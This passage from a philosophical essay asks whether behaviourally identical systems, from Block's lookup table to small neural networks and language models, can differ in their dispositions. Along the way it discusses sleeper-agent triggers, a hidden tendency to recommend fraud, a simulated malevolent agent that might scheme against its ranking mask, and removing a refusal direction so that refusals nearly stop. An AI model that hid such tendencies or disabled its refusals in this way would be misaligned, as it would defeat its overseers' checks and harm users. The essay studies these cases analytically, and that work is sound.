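For comparison, Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, cites an estimate that the universe can store 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity provides extra storage. The tree would exceed that capacity after six to eight remarks. The tree grows even faster if messages are longer. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge up to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and estimates about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn.

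### The same dispositions by stipulation

Block defines psychologism as the claim that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour, in their behavioural dispositions and capacities, and in what they would have done if their inputs had been different, yet one could be intelligent and the other not. His argument therefore concerns whether intelligence is anything beyond behavioural dispositions, and it does not show that dispositions are anything beyond behaviour.

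Block's argument works best if dispositions are nothing beyond counterfactual input-output behaviour. If two systems could give the same output on every input and still have different dispositions, a behaviourist could say that Aunt Bertha has the disposition that makes a person intelligent and that the table lacks it. Block rules out this reply by treating a disposition, to a first approximation, as a list of statements that if a certain input occurs, a certain output follows. This is close to the simple conditional analysis, though he admits in a note that it has problems.

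He also admits that his machine falls a little short of what he promised, because replying sensibly is not the same as replying exactly as some real person would. He suggests that the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out what she would say.

We can imagine a similar table for the tax model that lists the probability of each output for every possible input. If the model recommends fraud in one in a thousand replies to some message, so does a machine that draws its replies from the table. The colleague can say that the model and the machine have the same disposition to recommend fraud and still agree with Block that the machine does not think.

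The uneasy engineer can still use Block's example if she describes the disposition in mental terms. Suppose she fears that the model is disposed to *deceive* its users, and suppose that deceiving people requires beliefs and intentions. If Block's machine has neither, it cannot deceive anyone, even though it prints the same falsehoods as the model. The colleague will answer that the two are equally likely to mislead a user, and that the extra difference comes only from what she means by "deceive". He is right about the outputs, but people normally use "deceive" for something intentional. Block's example therefore threatens the reductionist view if that view covers dispositions like this one, but not if it covers only tendencies to produce certain outputs.

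### Could the table exist?

Block knows that his strings outnumber the particles in the universe, but he says the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also speculates that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so that all the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber objects that physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter can be divided.

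Shieber grants that the machine is conceivable and asks what a judge could learn from a conversation in our universe. On a very generous estimate, the universe can hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a table covering every conversation of n characters needs roughly 2ⁿ entries. The number of entries reaches 10²⁰⁰ at about 670 characters, which is less than a minute of speech. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, then allows for the time a signal takes to travel through the machine's memory, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius, storing a terabit in each cubic centimetre, could sustain a conversation for 5.6 seconds.

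A judge hears only a few conversations, so Shieber also needs a way to infer a general capacity from them. Suppose the judge picks k sequences of remarks at random. A machine that would reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences has a probability of less than e^(−k/16) of replying sensibly to at least 75% of those picked. This bound is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and about 1 in 10²⁷ for k = 1,000.

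This is excellent evidence of intelligence, since even intelligent people sometimes give silly replies, but it would not rule out a rare trigger like those of the sleeper agents.

Shieber's calculations show that anything that passes a few minutes of free questioning is not a complete lookup table. In the later paper, Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to the Turing test. That is fair if the test is meant for things that can exist, but it does not answer the objection to a definition of intelligence, which must also classify imaginary machines correctly.

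Someone could change the definition to require that a system reply sensibly without an exponentially growing search. Block points out that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on how a system produces its replies.

Block also gives an example showing that a complete table need not be enormous. A person who is nearly blind and can only blink has so few possible visual inputs and responses that, he suggests, an ordinary laptop could store them all. He uses the example against a theory of visual experience, so it does not bear directly on intelligence.

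### Does the table lack intelligence?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often present the lookup-table machine, which philosophers call "Blockhead", as a decisive objection to Turing's test. Some philosophers accept that the machine is unintelligent but give a different reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) argues that it is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing, and that the example supports a version of behaviourism.

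The machine does run out of replies when the hour is over, and it cannot discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished the tape. Block replies that no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, and that a castaway can be intelligent without knowing the news. But Ben-Yami's general strategy is a good one for a behaviourist, because any difference in how the machine and Aunt Bertha behave might explain why we think only one of them is intelligent. The strategy stops working once we stipulate that they would behave identically in every situation.

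McDermott doubts that we can be sure the machine is unintelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, and we agree that it thinks. If it runs for only an hour, it has a finite number of possible states, so another program could automatically convert it into a tree with a separate branch for every conversation. Similarly, a drinks machine built to take ten coins could have a separate state for each number of coins received, instead of cycling through two states. McDermott regards this conversion as a program optimisation, and argues that we should attribute to the tree whatever mental states the original had.

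Block's supporters can answer that the conversion removes the thinking, so the tree keeps the program's replies but not its mind. The original program might work out a remark about gardens from what it has stored about plants and the weather, while the tree only follows a branch that someone has already worked out. A person who reads products from a multiplication table is likewise not multiplying. This answer doesn't refute McDermott's more modest point that the table is not trivial even though the lookup procedure is, and that someone who judges the whole machine by that procedure may be looking at the wrong part.

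A behaviourist can also accept that the machine thinks. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version in which a computer full of spreadsheets replaces your brain. The computer finds your current sensory input in one column, sends your muscles the instruction in the next column, and opens the spreadsheet whose number is in the third. Pelczar stipulates that your body keeps all its old dispositions.

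Behaviourists would say that your mind is unchanged. Most functionalists would deny or at least doubt this, because they think the brain's internal wiring matters and the spreadsheets have the wrong kind. Pelczar defends a less common form of functionalism in which only the brain's inputs, outputs and the relations between them matter, so the spreadsheets would think as you do. All of them can agree about what your body would do in any situation but disagree about whether that is enough for a mind.

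### A harmless system with a malevolent part

Block's machine seems to have too little going on inside it, while an imaginary system from an online discussion of AI safety seems to have too much. The participants were debating whether a language model is *aligned*, meaning roughly that it has the values its developers want, if its outputs always reflect those values. One participant thought that it is, and used the imaginary system to challenge the others.

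For each request, the system creates a simulation of Satan and works out how much he would like each possible reply. It then picks a reply at random from near the bottom of his ranking, between the 2nd and 5th percentiles, and destroys the simulation. If the replies it releases are harmless whatever anyone types, is the system misaligned because it simulates Satan?

Let u(x, y) be how much Satan likes reply y to request x. A twin system simulates a saint whose liking for each reply is −u(x, y), and picks from between the 95th and 98th percentiles of the saint's ranking. The Satan system picks from the same replies, so the two systems have the same input-output function. Anyone who thinks that only the Satan system is misaligned must think alignment depends on something besides that function.

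One participant was willing to say that an inner motive can exist even if it has no power. On this view, whether a system contains a malevolent motive is a separate question from how much influence the motive has, and researchers should try to measure the influence. Destroying the simulation after each reply doesn't change whether the motive exists, since someone who lives for only a minute can be malevolent for that minute.

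There are also practical reasons to prefer the saint system. If an engineer removed the ranking step and let the simulated character write the replies, the Satan system would become dangerous but the saint system would not. Satan might also work out how the system uses his preferences and pretend to hate the replies he wanted it to release. The example assumes that this never happens, so its Satan must either be unable to scheme or fail through bad luck.

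On the other hand, people who use the two systems receive exactly the same replies, so any complaint they had about one would seem to apply equally to the other. Another participant suggested that a good system may need to generate terrible ideas in order to reject them. A careful adviser considers bad plans, and a security expert has to work out how a burglar would break in. Someone else argued that we have to judge models by their outputs because we can't reliably read their thoughts. That is a reason to use outputs as evidence, but it doesn't show that there is nothing else to know.

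If the simulated Satan suffers, or if the system simulates victims for him, the system's internal processing matters morally even when every reply is harmless. The participant who defended terrible ideas accepted this. However, this moral concern does not show that the system is disposed to harm its users.

A functionalist might question whether the system contains Satan at all. If it contains only a list of scores, and a high score makes it less likely to release a reply, then the scores work like a measure of dislike. Calling them Satan's preferences would be no more accurate than calling them the saint's preferences with the sign reversed. To contain a malevolent agent, the system would need more than scores, such as a simulated character with beliefs and plans who would pursue harmful ends if the rest of the system did not prevent it.

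If it does contain such a character, the ranking step acts as a mask inside the system. The colleague can say that Satan is disposed to do harm and the system is not, much as the acid in a sealed car battery is corrosive although the battery is safe to pick up. He can still explain Satan's disposition as a fact about what the simulated Satan would output given certain inputs. But he then has to consider the input-output functions of a system's parts as well as that of the whole. The uneasy engineer may feel that this is what she was asking for. If the tax model contains a part that would recommend fraud on its own, and the rest of the model always stops it, she can now say what she means by a suppressed tendency without pointing to a conversation that would bring it out.

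### From imagined machines to trained networks

One imaginary case can refute a definition. Block's example is a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive, which we can reject without having a better one. But this works only if people agree about the case. Hardly anyone thinks paper clips are alive, whereas McDermott and Pelczar both give reasons to doubt that Block's machine is mindless. People can agree on every detail of how the Satan system works and still disagree about whether to call it misaligned. The example shows that we can separate the goals of a part from the behaviour of the whole, but it doesn't settle which of the two "aligned" should describe.

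We can learn much less from imagined cases about trained networks. A network with eight billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token inputs, and storing a one-token reply to each would take about 170 billion bits. A network of this size therefore cannot be a complete lookup table even for two-token inputs. It may have memorised some replies, but it must produce most of them by methods that work for many inputs. This does not show what those methods are, or whether any of them resembles a person's reasoning.

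The Satan example also rests on two assumptions that would be the hardest to establish about a real model: that it contains a malevolent agent and that no input will produce a harmful reply. A developer who found signs of such an agent would have good reason to doubt the second. The example doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a system, either. Training that scores only outputs would score the Satan system and its saintly twin equally, so which one it produced, if either, would depend on which was easier to reach from the network's starting weights.

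## Two speakers who accept the same sentences but learned them differently

Nobody could build Block's table for a whole human language, but a person could memorise what each of a hundred sentences means. Philosophers have used languages this small to ask whether two people who understand the same sentences might still differ in what they know. In answering, they consider how a speaker would learn and forget, as well as what the speaker would say.

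### Quine's challenge

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammars. One grammar follows the old Latin grammarians, and the other is the linguist Otto Jespersen's more streamlined system. Both allow the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Quine says that both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it truly, but that each *guides* only the boys who learned it. In his sense, a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it.

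Most native speakers of English could not state the rules of either grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky nevertheless held that speakers have one system of rules implicitly in mind, so one of two equivalent grammars could be right about them and the other wrong. Quine asks what could make this true. Asking the speakers would not help. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. A linguist who asks a speaker which division is real doesn't yet understand the question, since the aim was to find out what "real" means here.

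Quine defends the notion of a disposition against Chomsky, who had complained that the probability of his uttering a given English sentence was indistinguishable from that of his uttering a given Japanese one. Quine replies that solubility would be just as useless a notion if it meant the probability of dissolving, whether or not the thing was in water. He asks only that any talk of implicit guidance "link up somehow with the native's dispositions to behave in observable ways". The sentences speakers accept can't provide this link, because equivalent grammars allow the same sentences. He suggests that speakers might differ in how they are willing to transform a sentence, or in what they infer from it. A reductionist can agree, since a request to turn a sentence into a question is just another input.

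### Evans's hundred sentences

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, took up the problem in 1981 with a language of ten names and ten predicates. The name a refers to John and b to Harry, the predicate F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", and so on. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so Fa means that John is bald. The language has a hundred such sentences.

One speaker has learned the meanings of the hundred sentences separately. Another has learned what each name and each predicate means, along with a rule for combining them. Both give every sentence the same meaning. We could say that the second speaker's theory merely describes them both. *Knowledge of Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a cyclist whose path round a corner obeys complicated equations that the cyclist need not know.

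Evans agreed that speakers do not believe such a theory in the ordinary sense. Wright (1986) explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill. A person who believes that something is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from the family, or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else the person believes and wants, whereas the rat can only avoid the food. A speaker's grasp of the rule for combining F and a likewise serves only to produce and understand sentences. Evans therefore proposed that to know a theory of meaning *tacitly* is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own entry in the theory. The phrase-book speaker has a hundred of these, one for each sentence, while the other speaker has one for each word.

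The two sets of dispositions lead to different predictions about memory. If the second speaker forgets what a refers to, they stop understanding all ten sentences about John at once but still understand the other ninety. The phrase-book speaker has no entry for a, and can forget Fa while still understanding Ga. If an illness erased ten of the phrase-book entries at random, the probability that all ten shared a name, or all shared a predicate, would be about 1 in 870 billion.

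They would also learn differently. Suppose a teacher introduces a new name, k, by explaining that Fk means that Mary is bald. The second speaker can work out that k refers to Mary and then understand Gk without help. The phrase-book speaker has learned only Fk and must be taught the other nine sentences containing k one by one.

A reductionist can easily reply that the two speakers in the example about Mary never had the same counterfactual behaviour, because they would respond differently to Gk, a new input. They matched only on the original hundred sentences. To test reductionism properly, we need two systems that match on every input they can receive.

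Suppose two small networks each take one name and one predicate and return a number that stands in for a meaning. The hundred name-predicate pairs are the only possible inputs. One network, the list network, stores a separate number W(i, j) for each pair of name i and predicate j. The other stores a number u(i) for each name and a number v(j) for each predicate, and returns their sum. If W(i, j) = u(i) + v(j) for all hundred pairs, the networks are functionally equivalent.

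Suppose a trainer decides that the output for Fa is too high by 1, and takes one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1. In the list network, the output for Fa falls by 0.1 and nothing else changes. In the other network, u(a) and v(F) both fall by 0.1, so the output falls by 0.2 for Fa, and by 0.1 for nine other sentences about John and nine other sentences about baldness. So the speakers still differ when there are no untried inputs left, but only in what would happen if someone changed the networks.

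### Davies and the common cause

Evans treated patterns of learning and forgetting as evidence of a causal structure inside the speaker. Martin Davies, who developed the idea, showed that forgetting can be misleading evidence. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts his example of a speaker who stores the hundred meanings separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and if one supply fails, a whole row or column dies. If a row happens to hold the ten sentences containing the name *a*, this speaker can lose exactly the sentences that someone who forgot the name would lose. Yet the speaker still has only a list, because the nutrients connect the cells regardless of what is in them.

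Davies therefore added a test of revision. Suppose both speakers discover that they misinterpreted Fa, because a refers to Jack, not John. The speaker with a single entry for a corrects that entry, which changes how they interpret all ten sentences containing a. The speaker with the grid corrects only the cell for Fa and still interprets the other nine sentences as being about John.

Revision can also distinguish two theories that are much more alike. One has ten entries for names, ten for predicates and a separate rule for combining them, which makes twenty-one. The other builds the rule into each predicate's entry and needs only twenty. Suppose the language changes so that combining a name with a predicate now describes what the person was like yesterday. A speaker with the separate rule changes it once, and the meanings of all hundred sentences change. A speaker without it has to change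 all ten predicate entries, and might for a while read the F sentences in the new way and the G sentences in the old.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why nobody could invent another nutrient story to defeat the revision test. It isn't hard to invent one. The phrase-book speaker could have a habit that works like a word processor's search-and-replace, so that correcting "John" in one of the ten entries about a corrects it in all of them. This speaker passes the revision test but, on hearing Fa, still looks up one entry in a list of a hundred. The test detects how the speaker updates the list, which may differ from how the speaker understands sentences. This objection is weaker for the two small networks, because the trainer applies the same updating procedure to both, so any difference in the result has to come from how the networks themselves are built.

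Davies mainly wanted a common cause for a speaker's understanding of related sentences. In the second speaker, one internal state contributes to understanding all ten sentences about John (Fa, Ga and so on), whereas the phrase-book speaker has a separate state for each. Patterns of learning, forgetting and revision are evidence of which arrangement a speaker has, but each can mislead.

### A refutation or a longer list of dispositions?

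Evans provided much of what Quine had asked for, because the difference between the speakers shows up in observable behaviour in observable circumstances, once the circumstances include lessons and loss of memory. A behaviourist can count these dispositions along with the rest. This is natural for people, since nobody can hold a person's brain fixed while they hear a lesson, and the lesson is an input that also changes the person who receives it.

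A language model can learn a fact from its prompt or through updates to its weights. Two functionally equivalent models must respond identically to a prompt explaining that k refers to Mary, but they may respond differently after a trainer teaches them the same fact by updating their weights. The reductionist counts only behaviour with the weights fixed, and so leaves out learning through weight updates. Researchers have tested this kind of learning in real models by suppressing a skill and measuring how quickly it returns with further training.

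The reductionist can say, as he did about the tax model, that how a system would change is a different matter from how it is disposed now. That answer is less convincing here, because the second speaker seems to understand the name a *today*, and the phrase-book speaker seems not to, even if neither ever learns or forgets another word. The reductionist can add dispositions to learn and forget to his list, but this gives up the restriction to fixed weights. Or he can say that "understands the name" describes the categorical basis of the speaker's dispositions rather than naming a disposition.

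The second reply is consistent, and Evans's example does not refute it. But the reply implies that understanding a word is not a disposition, though many people would regard it as a clear case of one. Davies's common cause also goes beyond the longer list that a behaviourist would accept. If search-and-replace and a few other devices made the phrase-book speaker match the second speaker in every pattern of learning and forgetting, a behaviourist would have to say that no difference remained. Davies could still say that one uses a single state where the other uses ten, which is a functionalist difference.

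### Budding's case for language models

Davies (1990) set out conditions under which a neural network would have tacit knowledge, and argued that networks of the usual kind could not meet them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that today's language models can meet them. Her example is a network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

Davies's first condition is that the inputs and outputs must stand for something, which words do. The main condition, *causal systematicity*, is that when a group of input-output pairs shares a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism must produce all the outputs in the group. All the prompts about the Eiffel Tower should lead to "Paris" through one mechanism, and all those about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin" through another. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would fail this condition.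 Finally, the inputs in a group must share some property that sends them to the same mechanism. Davies calls this *syntactic structure*, though it has nothing to do with grammar.

He thought networks failed on this last point. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context, so the pattern for "coffee" may differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Without a shared property, he argued, nothing ensures that the two phrases engage the same mechanism.

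Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models have an embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes that it is enough for similar inputs to have similar lists, since this can lead the network to process them in the same way.

In a standard language model, the embedding layer gives a token the same list of numbers in every sentence, and later layers adapt it to the context. For a repeated word, the embedding layer therefore supplies the identical property that Davies wanted. But it can't by itself detect that two differently worded phrases refer to the same building. Closeness between two points also doesn't guarantee a common cause, because a network can treat nearby points very differently.

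Budding therefore relies on an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disturbed the activations of a language model, GPT-J, until it stopped giving the right answer to prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in the middle layers' MLP modules, which process each token separately, mattered most. The team then altered the weights of one such module so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also gave the new answer to paraphrases of the prompt, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. After a similar edit placed the tower in Berlin, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

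Budding would expect this pattern from a common cause, whereas an edit to a memorised prompt should affect only that prompt. She calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always spread to paraphrases and sometimes affected unrelated facts, perhaps because the same units take part in many computations. She also cites Peter Hase and colleagues, who found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the tracing had located the fact.

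That finding suggests a more serious objection, which is that an edit can create a new common cause. Suppose someone pins a note reading "a now refers to Harry" over the phrase-book speaker's list. All ten answers about John will change together, even though ten separate entries produced the old ones. The spread of the edit is good evidence that the paraphrases reach the edited module in a similar enough form for one change to affect them all, which is close to Budding's weakened version of the third condition. It is weaker evidence that one stored fact produced all the original answers. The restoration experiment tests this more directly because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it would have to show that the same state matters across many prompts about the same fact.

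There is also a dispute about whether any of this counts as knowledge. Wright objected that a causal structure matching a theory of meaning might be sensitive only to the form of words. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge is not a kind of knowledge, because it has no connection with a speaker's reasons or concepts. Budding sets the question aside, and *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article on her university's news site, Cursor, reports that she regards it as a limited form of knowledge. A common cause could still matter to the two engineers even if it is not called knowledge.

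Davies's account would only partly help the uneasy engineer. If the early tax model's fraudulent advice had one common cause, she could reasonably speak of a single tendency rather than thousands of separate bad answers, and hope to remove it with one change. But Davies's main condition concerns mechanisms that produce a pattern in a network's outputs. If no input to the retrained model would bring out the bad advice, there is no such pattern for a common cause to explain. The old mechanism might survive because it does some other job, such as helping the model recognise fraud and warn against it. On Davies's account, the model would then know about fraud, which is not the same as being inclined to recommend it.

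## Small networks that compute the same function in different ways

The list network and the sum network gave the same output for all hundred sentences, but a correction to one sentence spread to others only in the sum network. It is easy to make pairs of networks that match in every output but respond differently to interference or training. Working through a small pair by hand makes it easier to tell which of these differences are relevant to a network's dispositions.

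### Two ways to multiply by three

Many networks use *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(5) = 5 and ReLU(−5) = 0. In the networks here, each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) multiplies the input by its input weight, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by its output weight. The network outputs the sum of these results.

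Networks A and B each take one number, x, and have two hidden units with input weights 1 and 2. The output weights are 1 and 1 in A, and 1.5 and 0.75 in B. For positive x,

A(x) = 1 · x + 1 · 2x = 3x

B(x) = 1.5 · x + 0.75 · 2x = 3x.

If x is zero or negative, every hidden unit outputs zero. Both networks therefore compute 3·ReLU(x), so their outputs match on every possible input.

Removing the second hidden unit from each network leaves A computing ReLU(x) and B computing 1.5·ReLU(x), because that unit contributed two thirds of A's output and half of B's.

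Now suppose a trainer trains both intact networks on one example, with input 1 and target output 0. The trainer takes one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01. Both networks output 3, so the error is 3, and the step lowers each weight by 0.03 times the other weight of the same unit. In A, the first unit's weights both fall from 1 to 0.97, and the second unit's weights fall from 2 and 1 to 1.97 and 0.94. For positive x, A now computes (0.97 × 0.97 + 1.97 × 0.94)x, or about 2.79x. After the same step, B computes about 2.77x.

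The uneasy engineer could see this as a small-scale version of her worry about the tax model. The two networks behave identically on every input, but one loses its old behaviour slightly faster than the other.

### How much of the difference is only scale

A network with one hidden unit can also compute 3·ReLU(x). Its weights could be 1 and 3, or both could be √3, because multiplying a unit's input weight by any positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number never changes what the network computes. But after the same training step, the network with weights 1 and 3 computes about 2.70x, and the one with equal weights computes about 2.82x. That gap is about five times as large as the gap between A and B, even though the two one-unit networks compute the function in the same way, using a single hidden unit.

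A short formula covers all these cases. Let S be the sum of the squares of all the weights. Any network of this kind that computes 3·ReLU(x) with positive weights will, after the step, have a slope of

3 − 0.03S + 0.0027.

How the computation is split among the units affects the result only through S. We can therefore rescale each unit in A and B until its two weights are equal, and compare the networks again.

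| Network | Weights of each unit (input, output) | S | Slope after the step | Slope without the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 7 | 2.79 | 1 |
| B | (1, 1.5) and (2, 0.75) | 7.81 | 2.77 | 1.5 |
| A, evened out | (1, 1) and (√2, √2) | 6 | 2.82 | 1 |
| B, evened out | (√1.5, √1.5) twice | 6 | 2.82 | 1.5 |
| One unit, uneven | (1, 3) | 10 | 2.70 | – |
| One unit, even | (√3, √3) | 6 | 2.82 | – |

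The evened-out versions of A and B respond identically to the step, and will do so under any further gradient descent on the same examples, because each step multiplies every weight in both networks by the same factor. Removing the second unit still affects them differently. So the original A and B responded differently to training only because their weights differed in scale, but the difference in how they divide the computation does not depend on scale.

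The two tiny multiplying networks, one with weights 1 and 6 and the other with weights 2 and 3, also differ only by rescaling, so their different responses to training are no reason to think they work in importantly different ways. The list network and the sum network are a better example, because no rescaling would stop a correction to Fa from spreading in the sum network.

Rescaling can also mislead researchers who compare the activations of larger networks. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) points out that a network's hidden activations depend on an arbitrary choice of scale and ordering as well as on the function it computes. When Armenta rescaled image-recognition networks without changing what they computed, none of the eight similarity measures that returned a value scored the old and new activations as exactly equivalent.

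The one-unit network with weights 1 and 3 would change more under this training than the evenly weighted network, and the simple conditional analysis lets us call that a disposition. But it would be odd to say that it is more *willing* to stop tripling its input, because the difference in speed depends on the trainer's settings as much as on the network. Training it at a learning rate of 0.006 would give a slope of about 2.82, the same as training the evenly weighted network at 0.01.

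Suppose someone trains the tax model on a few examples of fraudulent advice and it quickly goes back to recommending fraud. Before concluding that the old tendency was still there, the engineer should check whether the model picks up unrelated habits just as quickly. If it does, it may simply be easy to change through training. Experiments on relearning in language models need the same kind of comparison.

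### Hidden layers that look like elephants

Larger hidden layers allow much more variety. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the different ways that networks with two layers of weights and no ReLUs can compute the same function. Such a network multiplies a list of input numbers x by a matrix W₁ to get its hidden activations, then multiplies these by a matrix W₂, so its output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the outputs unchanged because M⁻¹ and M cancel, but it can rotate, stretch or shear the hidden activations.

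In one example, the network had to learn where items belonged in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed an elephant, a shape unrelated to the hierarchy.

Some of these solutions agree only on the training data and may give different outputs for new kinds of input. Others, the least-squares solutions, all have the same product W₂W₁ and so compute the same function on every input, yet their hidden activations can have almost any arrangement. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a network's dispositions from its hidden activations, since quite different activations can lead to the same behaviour.

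Yet trained networks often do have hidden layers that reflect their tasks. Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation and found that resistance to random noise in the weights favours such layers. Resistance to noise in the inputs doesn't favour them, and neither does good performance on new data, because solutions with arbitrary hidden layers can generalise just as well. The expected error from weight noise grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations on the training data and the squared output weights. For the networks that triple x, with x = 1 as the only training input, this sum is S. Its lowest possible value is 6, which every evened-out version reaches.

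The researchers then trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They changed its weights so that its activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave any training image. The same labels are therefore compatible with very different activations, but the modified network may not compute the same function as the original, since its probabilities and its labels for other images could have changed.

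They also tried changes that preserve the function exactly, such as rescaling units, adding units with no effect on the output, and replacing one unit with two copies whose output weights are half as large. (Network B, for example, comes from splitting the unit with weights 1 and 3 into two units with weights 1 and 1.5, then rescaling the second.) When the team added noise to the weights, digit recognition declined faster in most of these enlarged networks than in the original.

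A functionalist can cite this as a difference between networks with the same input-output function, because it depends on what their internal parts do. A reductionist will say it concerns how well a disposition would survive damage. Two glasses can be equally fragile even if one would lose its fragility more easily in an oven.

The evened-out versions of A and B show that it isn't always clear what counts as the same representation. Braun and colleagues compare hidden layers by multiplying each unit's activations for two inputs and adding the products across units. For positive inputs x and x′, this gives 3xx′ in both networks, so their representations match by this measure. The hidden layers as a whole are the same up to a rotation, but their individual units differ, and removing a single unit has different effects in the two networks.

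### A network with a loop and its twin without one

Differences in wiring are harder to dismiss as differences in scale. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks that produce the same outputs, although only one has feedback loops.

The *recurrent* network has four units, each of which is on or off. At every step, each unit takes input from the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly between 78% and 85% of the time. The experimenter sets the state of unit 1 as the input and reads its state two steps later as the output.

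Without mistakes, the output would always equal the input. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each combine the starting values of unit 1 and two other units. When unit 1 combines these results at the next step, the starting values of units 2, 3 and 4 each appear twice and cancel out, but unit 1's starting value appears three times and remains. With the mistakes, the output matches the input about 57.8% of the time.

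The other network is a *feed-forward* chain, in which information travels in only one direction. Each unit after the first copies the one before it correctly about 69.7% of the time. If the experimenter sets unit 1 and reads unit 3 two steps later, the value has been copied twice. The output is right if both copies are right or both are wrong, which again happens about 57.8% of the time. The two networks have the same probabilities from all 16 starting states.

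He and colleagues use the pair to study *integrated information*, a measure of how much more a system's parts constrain its past and next states together than they would if the system were divided where division makes the least difference. One contested theory identifies integrated information with consciousness. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of it and the chain has none, because cutting the connections into the chain's first unit changes nothing.

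The match holds only at a delay of two steps. If the experimenter reads unit 1 of the recurrent network and the second unit of the chain after one step, their probabilities of being on can differ by as much as 0.477. After three steps, with the chain's fourth unit as its output, the difference can still reach 0.074. He and colleagues prove that for any delay, every recurrent network of this general type has a matching feed-forward network, but it may need many more units. Their construction uses 44 units to match a four-unit network at a delay of ten steps.

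The pair is therefore less of a problem for the reductionist than it first seems. If the output at other delays counts as behaviour, the networks are not functionally equivalent, because reading the output at a different time tells them apart. They match only if we count the two-step output alone and ignore the rest of what they do.

### The cost of finding out how a network works

Experimenters who can record a network's interior units don't need to change the delay to identify the network. He and his colleagues calculate that recording one interior unit, with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, would be expected to give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units would take about four trials. Recording only the input and the two-step output would leave the odds unchanged after any number of trials.

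They generalise this into a law about what it costs to establish a claim about a mechanism. Suppose the claim is that a network has more than a certain amount of integrated information. Let θ be the network's actual mechanism and let H be the set of mechanisms for which the claim is false, including those on its boundary. The experimenter can take various actions a, such as setting one unit and recording another, and spends a fraction w_a of the trials on each. P_θ^a is the probability distribution of the results of action a. The *information distance* is

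D*(θ) = max_w inf_{θ′ ∈ H} Σ_a w_a · KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a).

The KL term is the average evidence that one trial gives for the actual mechanism over an alternative, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The formula takes the alternative that is hardest to rule out and the division of trials that best rules it out. If the experimenter accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim, the expected number of trials needed to be sure of establishing a true claim is at least

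log(1/α) / D*(θ).

With α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3. An information distance of 0.1 would then require at least 30 trials on average, and a distance of 0.001 would require at least 3,000. If the distance is zero, no amount of data will help. The recurrent network and the chain produce the same two-step outputs, so those outputs alone cannot show that the recurrent network has integrated information.

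With the law, we can answer the colleague's complaint that he doesn't know what the uneasy engineer is claiming, at least when her claim is about a mechanism. Two mechanisms that one kind of experiment can't distinguish can be easy to distinguish with another, and we can calculate how easy. The law doesn't settle whether a mechanism is a disposition.

He and colleagues also tested claims about working language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. For example, they looked for a single direction in a model's activations that its refusals depended on. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, removing such a direction cut the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. It took only 120 to 200 trials per model to establish that removal would stop refusals of more than 90% of harmful requests. A list of the requests each model refuses would not have shown this dependence, although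 the reductionist can fairly say that the disposition to refuse is distinct from what it depends on.

### Equal accuracy is not functional equivalence

Many reports of "the same behaviour with a different mechanism" concern networks with similar test scores, which is a much weaker match than computing the same function. Two networks that each get 96% of a set of yes-or-no questions right could disagree on up to 8% of them.

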